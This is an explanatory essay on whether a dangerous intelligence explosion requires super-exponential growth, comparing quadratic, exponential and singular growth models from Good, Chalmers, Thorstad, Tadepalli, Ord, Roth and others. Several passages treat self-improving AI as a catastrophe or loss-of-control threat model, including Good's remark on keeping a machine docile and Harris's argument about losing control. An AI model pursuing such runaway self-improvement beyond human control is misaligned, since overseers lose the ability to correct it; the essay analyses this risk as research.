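# Whether a dangerous intelligence explosion needs super-exponential growth, and how much quadratic growth would matter

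## What an intelligence explosion is and why its growth rate is disputed

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems help build more capable AI systems, which help build the next ones, until machines are far more capable than people. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, and it can include humans. For example, engineers who use one model to write the training code for its successor are running a weak form of the loop. Karthik Tadepalli observes in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) that AI companies already report faster research from using their own systems.

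Writers disagree about how fast the loop would run, and especially about the shape of the curve of capability (whatever general ability a writer is trying to model) over time. Some expect the curve to steepen until it is almost vertical. Others expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, making growth gentler, such as growth with the square of elapsed time. A few conclude that gentler growth would remove the danger. Some of this disagreement is factual, but some arises because "intelligence explosion" has at least two meanings in this literature.

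### Good's argument

The statistician Irving John Good gave the idea of an intelligence explosion its standard form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

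Good gave no growth rate for the intelligence explosion, and one passage allows for a slow process. A science-fiction story had imagined a machine that refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. Good answered that such a machine could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment.

Good said more about pace in an earlier lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959). He expected only a very short transition between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. He reasoned that a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was near some "critical size", after which it could work on its own successors. This argument is about when self-improvement starts, and it fits almost any shape of growth afterwards. Good also thought that the result could be utopia or the extermination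 of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

The weak point in the 1965 argument is its claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can build something better than people could, but that doesn't establish how large later improvements would be or how long each would take. A post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy makes this point by comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing power improves play less and less. If machine design behaves the same way, machine intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly, and the post concludes that there would be no explosion.

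### The growth shapes in words

Linear growth adds the same amount every year, as in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Quadratic growth adds an amount that rises by a fixed step each year, as in the squares 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, where the additions are 3, 5, 7 and 9. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year, so a quantity that doubles annually runs 1, 2, 4, 8, 16. The doubling sequence falls behind the squares at first but passes them at the seventh term, 64 to 49.

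What separates the squares from the doublings is the percentage rate. Going from 1 to 4 is a rise of 300%, from 4 to 9 a rise of 125%, from 9 to 16 a rise of 78%. The percentages keep shrinking towards zero, yet the numbers never stop growing and no ceiling holds them back. In super-exponential growth the percentage rate goes the other way and rises without limit, so that the quantity eventually overtakes every exponential. The most extreme case is singular growth, where the mathematical curve reaches infinity on a particular date. (Nothing physical can do this, so any such model has to fail somewhere before the date arrives.)

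People use "exponential" loosely for all the faster kinds of growth. In *Takeoff Speed*, the computer scientist Aaron Roth discusses a scenario in which a self-improving AI makes about one breakthrough a week at the start of February, one every three days at the start of March, one a day by March 20 and one a second by late on March 29. Roth calls this "exponentially-paced", but it is much faster than exponential. An exponential pace would take the same time for every tripling, whereas this one takes nearly three weeks to triple and then multiplies by 86,400 in nine days. The waits between breakthroughs shrink towards zero at the end of March, as they would in singular growth.

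### Definitions by outcome and definitions by growth

Good defined an intelligence explosion by its outcome, in which machines far surpass people. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon explicitly did the same in a 2012 survey of the evidence for an intelligence explosion, requiring "merely" that a program vastly outperform humans. Both definitions allow any growth curve that reaches that outcome.

If an intelligence explosion were defined only by its outcome, a climb that took a thousand years would qualify. Hardly anyone would call that an explosion, so writers tend to include pace in the definition. The philosopher David Chalmers, in a reply to commentators on *The Singularity*, describes an intelligence explosion as a rapid increase to intelligence far above the human level. An increase can be rapid without accelerating, just as a train can travel at a steady 300 kilometres an hour.

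Growth definitions require acceleration. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the hypothesis that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate, and that the acceleration will last until it produces a radical break in human history, with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people in control of what happens next. This definition specifies both an outcome and how it must be reached.

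Thorstad distinguishes two senses of "accelerates". In absolute terms, growth accelerates when each year adds more units than the year before. In relative terms, which economists usually use for growth rates, it accelerates only when the percentage rises. Linear growth accelerates in neither sense. Exponential growth accelerates only in absolute terms, and Thorstad thinks even this is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and twenty years with a doubling every two years. Thorstad says most authors have had something faster in mind. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18. Still, Thorstad's own summary of the hypothesis allows "prolonged exponential or even hyperbolic growth", and hyperbolic growth is the best-known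 kind of singular growth.

Whether the growth is prolonged matters as much as its shape, and early acceleration is weak evidence about what follows. World population grew from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model projected that it would reach infinity in 2026. Thorstad cites projections that it will instead level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance institute GovAI, offers a stricter and more formal growth definition. It covers explosions driven by software, with the number of human researchers and the stock of computing hardware both fixed. An explosion occurs if, from some point on, each further 1% increase in the level of AI technology raises that technology's percentage growth rate by at least some fixed fraction of a percent. This excludes temporary spurts and growth rates that settle at a constant level, so plain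 exponential growth, which qualifies under Thorstad's summary, is not an explosion for Tadepalli.

In Tadepalli's model, any growth that meets this condition also reaches infinity in finite time, so defining the explosion that way instead would give the same results. The two definitions can give different results in other models. Toby Ord, in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity in finite time.

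### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

*The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) falls between the two families. It takes the core sense of "singularity" to be an explosion through Good's recursive mechanism, whether or not anything speeds up or goes to infinity. The target outcome is a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. But the argument for reaching it rests on an assumption about growth, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

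Suppose people build the best machine they can, and it is 10% more intelligent than they are. By the proportionality thesis, the best machine it can design is 10% more intelligent than the best that people can design, and so 10% more intelligent than itself. That next machine can add another 10%, and so on. If superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence, a figure Chalmers uses as an example, the process reaches it after 49 generations.

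This growth is exponential in the number of generations, but it could take almost any form in years, because the thesis doesn't specify how long a generation takes. If every generation takes the same time, growth is exponential in years as well. If faster machines design their successors faster, it is super-exponential. If each generation takes about 5% longer than the one before, capability grows with the square of elapsed time, so someone could fully accept the proportionality thesis and still expect quadratic growth. Chalmers addresses timing in a separate premise, that such systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. He requires only that superintelligence arrive "soon after" the first machine to surpass humans, which he takes to mean within decades.

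Chalmers names diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. For example, a 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. Those gains would never compound to more than about 21% in total, however many generations followed. Chalmers responds that small differences in design ability among humans, such as that between Alan Turing and an average person, seem to make large differences to what gets designed. This is thin support for a thesis meant to hold over dozens of generations, and the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper criticizes Chalmers for arguing for the thesis only briefly. As a fallback, Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence, together with a large gain in speed, would produce at least some of the effects of an explosion.

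But halving is a very harsh form of diminishing returns. The squares have diminishing percentage gains too, and they pass every level eventually.

### One case, two verdicts

The table compares quadratic and exponential growth for a hypothetical AI that starts at human level, scored as 1, and reaches 100 ten years later.

| Years elapsed | Quadratic path | Exponential path |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
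| 1 | 3.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 7.8 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 361 | 10,000 |

The quadratic path's growth rate falls every year, from 261% in the first to 21% in the tenth, while the exponential path's stays at about 58% a year.

The quadratic path is an intelligence explosion by Good's standard and by Muehlhauser and Salamon's, because people are far behind within ten years. It also passes Chalmers's test if machines do the designing, since ten years is "within decades". It even fits the proportionality thesis. If each generation improves on the last by 10%, the first takes about twenty days and the final one about six months.

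Thorstad's hypothesis excludes this quadratic path because it is neither exponential nor hyperbolic, although it does accelerate in absolute terms, adding 2.6 units in the first year and 17 in the tenth. If the scores stand for Tadepalli's technology level, the path also falls well short of Tadepalli's definition, which requires the percentage growth rate to rise, whereas here it falls. Other growth definitions could include a quadratic path. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* defines a software explosion as one in which AI-driven software improvements alone suffice for "rapid and accelerating" progress. Whether a quadratic path is accelerating depends on whether the word refers to absolute gains or to the percentage growth rate.

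Somebody living through those ten years would find the verdict of the growth definitions strange. Between the start and year ten the quadratic path is ahead of the exponential one the whole way, by a factor of three at the halfway mark. The exponential path only pulls away afterwards, when both machines are already a hundred times past the human level. (All of this takes the scale for granted, and a different scale could change the shape of either curve.)

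### The sceptical argument

The case for relaxing about self-improving AI, in the form that depends on growth shape, has three premises:

1. A catastrophe from self-improving AI requires an intelligence explosion.
2. An intelligence explosion requires exponential or faster growth.
3. Diminishing returns rule out exponential or faster growth.

So there is no catastrophe to fear.

The pieces come from different writers, some of whom hold them more cautiously than this. Roth comes close to the first two, writing that, as far as he can tell, the possibility of an exponentially paced explosion is the main argument for spending time on superintelligent AI now. The word "now" makes this a claim about urgency, which is weaker than a claim that no catastrophe could ever happen. *CS 2881r Week 6 Recursive Self-Improvement*, a set of course notes, also links explosions to exponential growth. In its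 model, computing power grows along with intelligence, and if it lags behind, improvement is only polynomial and self-improvement "fizzles". Quadratic growth is polynomial, so it would count as a fizzle by that standard even if it produced a hundredfold gain in ten years.

*The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* makes an informal case for diminishing returns. It argues that feedback loops often produce spiralling growth for a while, as with smartphones from 2010 to about 2015, but that every loop eventually meets a limiting factor. For AI, the limit might be hardware, training data or the rising difficulty of further progress. This is surely right, but it leaves open where the limit lies, and smartphones reached theirs only after they had filled the market. Thorstad makes a more developed case, starting from the tendency of good ideas to become harder to find.

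In any case, "rule out" is too strong. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives empirical evidence that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. Tadepalli gets an explosion in 49% of simulation runs under the strictest of the definitions above. Tadepalli warns against reading that figure as a probability, since the runs draw on noisy inputs chosen to span the published estimates, but it does suggest that the question is open.

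The bigger problem is that "explosion" has to mean the same thing in the first two premises, and it is hard to find a meaning that makes both plausible. If an explosion is defined by its outcome, as the arrival of machines far beyond humans, it is at least reasonable to think that a catastrophe requires one. But the ten-year case shows that such an explosion doesn't require exponential growth. If an explosion is defined by its growth rate, it requires exponential or faster growth by definition (Tadepalli's version requires even more), and the argument depends on the claim that a catastrophe requires an explosion. Somebody would have to argue that machines on a slower curve never become dangerous, become dangerous late enough for people to be ready, or lack goals that conflict with human interests. Diminishing returns alone don't establish any of these, though other arguments might.

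It is still reasonable to argue, more modestly, that slower growth might leave more time to notice and fix problems. Whether it does depends on how many years the growth takes, which can't be determined from the shape of the curve alone.

### Harris's opposite claim

The neuroscientist and writer Sam Harris (2016), in his TED talk *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, argued that the growth rate doesn't matter. He assumed that intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their intelligent machines because intelligence is so valuable, and that humans are probably nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. If so, he said, "any progress is enough to get us into the end zone", and neither exponential progress nor Moore's law, the long-running trend of doubling in computer hardware, is needed. Harris (2015) had made the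 same argument in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*: "We need only continue to produce better computers".

Taken literally, "any progress" is wrong. In Chalmers's example of halving gains, every generation makes progress, but capability never rises more than 21% above the starting point. The assumption that humans are far from the peak rules out a ceiling set by nature, but not one that comes from the improvement process itself. The claim does hold for growth without a ceiling, including quadratic and even linear growth, because such growth will pass any level of capability if it continues for long enough.

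That claim is about eventual arrival and includes no date. At Thorstad's illustrative rate of 2% a year, a thousandfold gain would take about 350 years. Harris called appeals to distant dates a non sequitur, arguing that nobody knows how long it will take to create the conditions for building superintelligence safely. But his reply compares the time needed for that safety work with the time until superintelligence arrives, which depends on the speed of progress. If superintelligence is fifty years away, there is ample time for safety work that takes twenty years but not for work that takes a hundred.

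## Growth shapes and the three meanings of "quadratic"

How soon a self-improving system reaches a given level depends on the shape of its growth curve and also on its pace. One short equation keeps the two apart:

dA/dt = kA^p

A stands for capability, and dA/dt for the speed at which capability is rising at a given moment. The constant k sets the pace. The power p, the feedback exponent, sets the shape, because it determines how much faster a more capable system improves. If p is 1, a system that is twice as capable improves twice as fast. If p is 2 it improves four times as fast, if p is 1/2 about 1.4 times as fast, and if p is 0 no faster at all. Economists have long used equations of this form, and Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford University, describes them as a common way to model recursive self-improvement. (He writes the exponent as r, a letter that economic models of AI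 research use for something else.)

### Solving the equation

If capability starts at 1 and p = 0, it rises at the constant rate k. After time t it is 1 + kt, which is a straight line when plotted against time.

The case p = 1/2 can be solved by tracking s, the square root of capability, so that A = s². When s rises by a tiny amount, A rises by 2s times that amount. Since A grows at the rate ks, s must grow at the constant rate k/2. Starting from 1, s reaches 1 + kt/2 after time t, so capability is (1 + kt/2)².

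With p = 1, capability grows by a constant proportion in each unit of time, like money under compound interest. It is proportional to e^(kt), where e is about 2.718.

When p = 2, capability A grows at rate kA². A small increase in A lowers its reciprocal, 1/A, by that increase divided by A², so the reciprocal falls at the constant rate k. If A starts at 1, the reciprocal after time t is 1 − kt, and capability is 1/(1 − kt). The reciprocal reaches zero at time 1/k, when capability becomes infinite.

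With k set to 1, the four solutions run as follows.

| Time | p = 0 (linear) | p = 1/2 (quadratic) | p = 1 (exponential) | p = 2 (hyperbolic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 7.39 | – |
| 10 | 11 | 36 | 22,026 | – |

Two real processes can have different values of k, but every column here uses the same one, which makes quadratic growth look slow. In the earlier ten-year comparison, k was 1.8 per year on the quadratic path and 0.46 on the exponential path, which is why the quadratic path stayed ahead.

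Doubling times show the difference in shape regardless of k. Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before in linear growth, about 1.4 times as long in quadratic growth, and the same time in exponential growth. With p = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings take a finite total time and the quantity reaches infinity within that time.

Every exponent p below 1 gives growth slower than exponential. This includes linear and quadratic growth, cubic growth (p = 2/3), growth with the tenth power of time (p = 0.9) and, in Ord's table of growth rates, growth with roughly the thousandth power (p = 0.999). If p is negative, a more capable system improves more slowly in absolute terms. With p = −1, capability rises only as the square root of time, though it still has no ceiling. Showing that growth is "sub-exponential" would therefore settle very little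 about how capable systems would be at any particular date. At time 10 in the table, an exponent of 0.99 gives 13,781, against 22,026 for a true exponential. The equation also doesn't specify the level of capability at which machines could overpower people, whatever the value of p.

The exponent is usually the net result of several effects. In the economic version that Ord sets out, A is computing efficiency, the amount of AI labour that a fixed stock of hardware supplies. More efficient AI amounts to more researchers, which speeds progress by an amount that depends on a parameter λ (lambda). But as efficiency rises, the remaining ideas get harder to find, at a rate that economists write as β (beta). The exponent is 1 + λ − β. Growth is singular if λ is larger than β, and sub-exponential if β is larger, because each gain in efficiency then adds too few researchers to keep up with the rising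 difficulty. Growth is quadratic when β exceeds λ by exactly one half.

### Three things that go by one name

Somebody who hears that AI progress is "quadratic" could understand the word in three ways, and only one of them is slower than exponential.

Quadratic growth means that capability rises with the square of elapsed time. It follows from p = 1/2.

Quadratic feedback means that the rate of improvement rises with the square of capability (p = 2), which leads to infinite capability in a finite time. A 1960 forecast of world population assumed the same kind of growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the forecast came from fitting a hyperbola to two thousand years of population figures, and that it put the date of infinite population at Friday 13 November 2026. That date has passed, and the prediction failed. According to *An overview of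 models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009), the figures had stopped fitting the curve around 1970.

Squares appear in feedback laws when two effects of the same quantity multiply. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, supposed that the number of computers and the power of each one both grow in proportion to the world's knowledge, so total computing power grows with the square of knowledge. If computers add to knowledge at a rate proportional to their total power, and people contribute at a steady pace, knowledge reaches infinity in finite time. If total computing power grows only in direct proportion to knowledge, knowledge grows exponentially. Moravec had expected the cases between these two to be tame, and was surprised that they were not.

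An older model, from the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), has much the same structure. It starts when machines with human-level ability begin to join the community of computer scientists. Spending on machines enlarges the community, and a larger community makes the price of computing fall faster, so each year's money buys more new members than the last. Together, these effects make the community's growth rate rise with the square of its size. The amount of computing a dollar buys initially doubles every four years. If the yearly budget could buy, at starting prices, machines equal to the entire human community, the community's size reaches infinity in the equations after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.51, which is less than five times as long as with the full budget.

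Solomonoff did not believe that growth would actually become infinite. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations fail before that point, most likely because computing costs cannot keep falling exponentially without radically new technologies. He still thought that the community would very likely grow at least a hundredfold in the 11 years of his middle case.

Ord's simplified version shows the mechanism. Suppose AIs are doing the research to double computing speed, and the first doubling takes them 2 years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes 1 year, the one after that half a year, and so on. The doubling times add up to 4 years, so infinitely many doublings happen by then.

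The remaining use of "quadratic" describes how much faster each generation of machines is than the first. Moravec wrote in terms of knowledge and computing power, and Ord restates his finding in terms of generations. Suppose the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, and that faster machines design their successors proportionately faster. If the first generation takes a year, the next takes a quarter of a year, then a ninth, then a sixteenth. The total never exceeds about 1.645 years, so infinitely many generations fit into less than twenty months. Capability, measured as speed, goes to infinity in that time without each generation having to be twice as fast as the last. The tenth generation, for example, is only 23% faster than the ninth.

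With a speed-up of only n, the waits are a year, half a year, a third, a quarter and so on, and their sum grows without limit, though extremely slowly. More than 12,000 generations fit into the first ten years, but the number is finite, and speed grows roughly exponentially.

The machines in the quadratic speed-up, with speeds of 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, could also produce quadratic growth. If every generation takes a year, perhaps because a chip factory or a long training run sets the schedule, speed rises with the square of elapsed time. If the designers' own speed sets the schedule, the same sequence of machines gets faster without limit in under twenty months. A critic who argues that successive systems will improve only quadratically has therefore left out how long each generation will take, which determines which kind of growth occurs. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey of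 research on recursive self-improvement, notes that larger gains in one generation don't necessarily shorten the next. In this case the percentage gains shrink, yet each generation can still take less time than the last.

### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth is exponential when p = 1, but any p above 1, however slightly, produces a singularity, meaning that A becomes infinite in a finite time. A later note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003), solves the equation with k = 1 and shows that the singularity comes later as p falls toward 1: at time 1 for p = 2, time 10 for p = 1.1, and time 100 for p = 1.01.

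Ord's August 2026 paper shows that this sharp division comes from the choice of equation. Under the feedback law dA/dt = A log A, for example, growth is super-exponential, but capability (A) never becomes infinite in finite time. The natural logarithm, log A, rises without limit as A grows, but more and more slowly. Capability has to start above 1 to grow, because the logarithm of 1 is zero. If it starts at 2, it reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, 1.1 million after three and about 27 quadrillion after four.

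This never becomes infinite because the doubling times, although they shrink towards zero, add up to a total with no limit. Going from 2 to 4 takes 0.69 units of time, from 4 to 8 takes 0.41, and from 8 to 16 takes 0.29. The nth doubling takes roughly 1/n, so the times shrink in the same way as for machines with a speed-up of n. Ord's general test is to add up the time needed for every small gain as capability rises without limit. If the total is finite, the growth is singular. Multiplying by the logarithm once more, to give A(log A)², is enough to make the total finite.

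Moravec had already found double-exponential growth of this sort in 2003, and Sandberg recounts a discussion in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil defended it. Kurzweil's example was a network in which doubling the users doubles the number of people served, but the value to each user rises only with the logarithm of the network's size. Ord gives a similar example for AI, in which A is the number of AI researchers and each contributes slightly more when there are more of them to learn from. He concedes that this kind of growth happens only in a narrow range of conditions. Some duplicated work, or ideas that get harder to find, could easily push growth out of that range. If feedback were continuous, he says, the possibility would barely be worth mentioning.

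### Improvement in steps

Each trip around a feedback loop takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. When a microphone near a loudspeaker howls, the sound has to cross the room before the microphone can pick it up again. Ord points out that at a distance of 30 metres, the volume would climb in steps of about a tenth of a second. In AI development the steps may last months or years, because a company has to design a model, train it and put it to work before the model can help with the next one.

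Capability never becomes infinite if the feedback law is applied in fixed steps, because only finitely many steps happen before any date and each adds a finite amount. It can still grow faster than any exponential. With p = 2, each step adds the square of current capability, so starting from 1, capability goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles each time. The continuous version with k = 1 reaches infinity at time 1, when the stepwise version has only reached 2.

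Li and colleagues get the same result from a model with a built-in delay. Their A is the quality of AI software, and for illustration they use a feedback exponent of 1.39 and an initial growth rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months. When improvements feed back instantly, software quality reaches infinity in just under 17 months. With any fixed delay between making an improvement and using it in research, even one day, quality grows double-exponentially and never reaches infinity.

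Generation time is different from doubling time, which also depends on how much each trip around the loop achieves. In the sequence above, the doubling time falls from a full step to 0.63 of a step, then 0.36, then 0.18, and keeps falling towards zero. Someone who tracked only the doubling time might conclude that a singularity was near, even though the generation time had not changed.

For a singularity, generation times themselves have to shrink. Ord proves a theorem with two conditions, both of which are necessary and which together are sufficient:

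1. The generation times, added up over infinitely many generations, have a finite sum.
2. Capability grows without bound as the generations go on.

He names the condition on generation times after Zeno, the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes involve completing infinitely many steps in a finite time. Generation times can shrink towards zero without meeting this condition, since 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on have no finite sum. The condition on capability is easier to meet, because adding the same amount each generation is enough. Chalmers's halving gains would fail it, however quickly they came, because they add up to a finite total.

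A process that fails one condition is not singular, however easily it meets the other. Ord illustrates this with two extreme processes. In the first, the nth generation takes 1/n as long as the first generation, and each generation multiplies capability by 2 to the power of its current value. In the second, generation times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, but the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability. Only the second process is singular, even though its gains are far smaller.

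Whether growth is singular doesn't determine how soon it passes a particular level of capability. Suppose that in both of these processes the first generation takes one year and capability starts at 1. The non-singular process goes to 2, 8 and 2,048, and after 25 months it reaches a number with 620 digits. The singular process takes about a century to reach infinity, and a year before then its capability is still below 500. A proof that singular growth is impossible would therefore offer little reassurance. Ord himself says that recursive self-improvement could be dangerous even if it only made progress ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve.

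### Floors, ceilings and phases

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. In the slowest feedback loops, designing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. Better methods for the main stage of model training take months to develop. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but that loop covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, and it would probably run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stayed the same. Each loop can get faster, but each probably has some minimum time.

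If generation time has a minimum, growth that would otherwise reach infinity in finite time settles into a slower form. Growth becomes exponential if each generation improves capability by a fixed percentage, and linear if each adds a fixed amount. It becomes quadratic if capability runs 1, 4, 9, 16 over successive generations, though possibly with a generation every week instead of every year.

Ord considers the fixed percentage quite plausible, and on that assumption he describes an intelligence explosion in phases. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall and the percentage growth rate climbs, so growth is super-exponential. Once generation times are near their minimum, growth is exponential again, at machine speed. Finally, capability levels off near a ceiling.

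A hypothetical example shows the size of the changes. Suppose each generation is 20% more capable than the last. The first generation takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, down to a minimum of one week. Without that minimum, capability would become infinite at ten years. With it, generation times stop falling after about 9.8 years, when capability is roughly 1,000 times its starting value. At ten years, capability is about 5,000 times its starting value. Growth is now only exponential, but it still multiplies capability by about 13,000 every year until something else limits it.

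An intelligence explosion could end at any of several ceilings. Ord notes that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could lose games that are stacked against it. Even the best possible silicon chips and neural networks may fall far short of what physics allows. Training data may lack whole kinds of knowledge, especially knowledge that people never put into words. Growth may also stall earlier because of some weakness in the system that began it. Ord warns against assuming that every intelligence explosion would end at the ultimate limits of intelligence.

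The standard model of growth with a ceiling is logistic growth, in which a braking term is negligible at first but later dominates. If the ceiling is 1,000 and capability starts at 1, the percentage growth rate is still about 90% of its original value when capability reaches 100. Someone measuring that hundredfold rise would see nearly exponential growth and might not suspect a limit.

Sandberg points to a limit that applies even to a civilization spreading through space. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume it can reach, and the resources inside, grow at most with the cube of elapsed time. Any growth that depends on physical resources must eventually become cubic or slower. This rules out a permanent exponential, but not quadratic growth, which is slower than cubic. (Knowledge might escape the limit, he adds, if its growth doesn't depend much on resources.)

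The faster models can still be useful despite these limits. Sandberg complains that the word "singularity" has led people to assume the idea involves a mathematical infinity and to dismiss it as unphysical. The equations of gravity also contain infinities, and physicists treat them as marking where the theory stops applying. A model with a singularity could fit AI progress well for years, across a huge range of capability, before it failed. Whether such a model fits anything at all is a hard empirical question.

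### What measurements can and cannot settle

Measuring a feedback exponent clearly above 1 over some range of capability would not be enough to show that growth is singular. It would imply a singularity under dA/dt = kA^p if p were the same at every level, but Ord objects that nobody knows that it is. Whether growth is singular depends on how long the whole climb in capability takes, and measurements cover only part of that climb. Growth could later slow down or become much faster than it was in the measured range.

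For instance, a system might improve with p = 1/2 until its capability reached 100 and with p = 2 after that. All the data from below 100 would show exactly quadratic growth, but the full curve would still be singular. If the exponents were reversed, extrapolating from the early data would wrongly predict a singularity. An exponent measured today is some evidence about later exponents, as Ord accepts, but it can't confirm or rule out singular growth unless there are independent reasons to trust the form of the equation.

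Rising growth rates are also weaker evidence that a curve will go vertical than many people would expect. Ord calculates that if capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the pattern continued, it would grow as e^(0.05t²), with t in months. Capability would grow about 1,300-fold in the first year and several trillionfold by the end of the second, but it would never become infinite.

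Noisy measurements of AI capability make it harder to tell which kind of growth is under way, especially near the border between two kinds, where tiny differences in the exponent lead to very different futures. Li and colleagues worked out how much data an ideal observer would need to tell accelerating progress from a steady exponential. This observer sees every improvement as it arrives, and knows the starting rate and how strong the acceleration would be if it existed. With their illustrative exponent of 1.39 and a 5% chance of error in either direction, their formula gives about 29 improvements if each makes the software 10% better. By then the software would be about 16 times better than at the start. If each improvement is 1%, the observer needs about 129 of them, by which point the software would be less than four times better. Real observers see only model releases, papers and partial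 records, so they would presumably need longer.

Ord would therefore also watch things such as how the exponent changes as capability rises and how far and how fast generation times can fall. He suggests that governments might require the leading AI companies to report their current generation times, especially for the two main stages of training, which are initial training on large amounts of data and later reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

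## Arguments that self-improvement would grow slower than exponentially

Two common reasons for expecting a feedback exponent below 1 are that research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and that some part of the process, such as experiments or human judgement, fails to keep pace with the rest. Roth's *Takeoff Speed* turns the first reason into a model simple enough to solve by hand, and one version of it gives exactly quadratic growth.

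### Roth's model

The model has two quantities. R is the amount of AI research done so far, and I is the intelligence of the system doing it. Research accumulates at a rate equal to intelligence, so a system that is twice as intelligent does twice as much research in a day. Intelligence depends in turn on accumulated research, through some function f:

dR/dt = I, where I = f(R)

If intelligence is f(x) = x, where x is accumulated research, doubling the research doubles the intelligence. Roth compares this to pumping water from a well, where twice the work brings up twice the water. He thinks most creative work has diminishing returns, so he also tries functions in which each additional unit of research adds less intelligence. Most of these have the form f(x) = x^(1−ε), where returns diminish faster when ε is larger. With ε = 1/3, for example, each 10% gain in intelligence takes about 15%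 more accumulated research.

To solve the model, put the two equations together, which gives dR/dt = R^(1−ε), and track the quantity R^ε. When R rises by a tiny amount, R^ε rises by εR^(ε−1) times that amount. Since R itself grows at the rate R^(1−ε), the two powers cancel and R^ε grows at the constant rate ε. If R starts at 1, then after time t:

R(t) = (1 + εt)^(1/ε)

I(t) = (1 + εt)^((1−ε)/ε)

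As ε shrinks to zero, both expressions approach e^t, which is exponential growth. At ε = 1/2 the exponent in the second formula is 1, so intelligence grows linearly. At ε = 1/3 the exponent is 2, so growth is quadratic.

| f(x) | ε | Intelligence | Intelligence at t = 1,000 | Accumulated research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | e^t | a number with 435 digits | e^t |
| x^(2/3) | 1/3 | (1 + t/3)² | about 112,000 | (1 + t/3)³ |
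| √x | 1/2 | 1 + t/2 | 501 | (1 + t/2)² |
| x^(1/3) | 2/3 | √(1 + 2t/3) | 26 | (1 + 2t/3)^1.5 |
| log x | – | no simple formula | about 9 | nearly linear |

Roth writes that with f(x) = x^(2/3), intelligence increases more slowly than a quadratic function. This is a slip, because intelligence then grows as (1 + t/3)², which is quadratic. He may have meant that it stays below t² after t = 1.5.

The case ε = 1/3 is the same as p = 1/2 in the general growth equation. Since I = R^(1−ε), a tiny rise in R raises I by (1−ε)R^(−ε) times as much. Multiplying by the speed at which R grows, and then writing R in terms of I, gives

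dI/dt = (1−ε) I^((1−2ε)/(1−ε))

So the feedback exponent is (1−2ε)/(1−ε), which is 1/2 when ε is 1/3, 0 when ε is 1/2, and −1 when ε is 2/3.

Roth concludes that even slight diminishing returns of this form reduce growth from exponential to a power of time. Exponential growth would require AI design to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, which he finds unlikely and contrary to experience. He also calls the model a toy that leaves out everything interesting about designing an AI.

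In Roth's most pessimistic case, f(x) = log x, intelligence is still below 17 after a million time steps. He says reaching 30 would take unimaginably long, and by the same equations it takes about 370 billion steps. In this case, he says, we don't need to worry about an explosion, and probably don't need to worry about superintelligence ever arriving.

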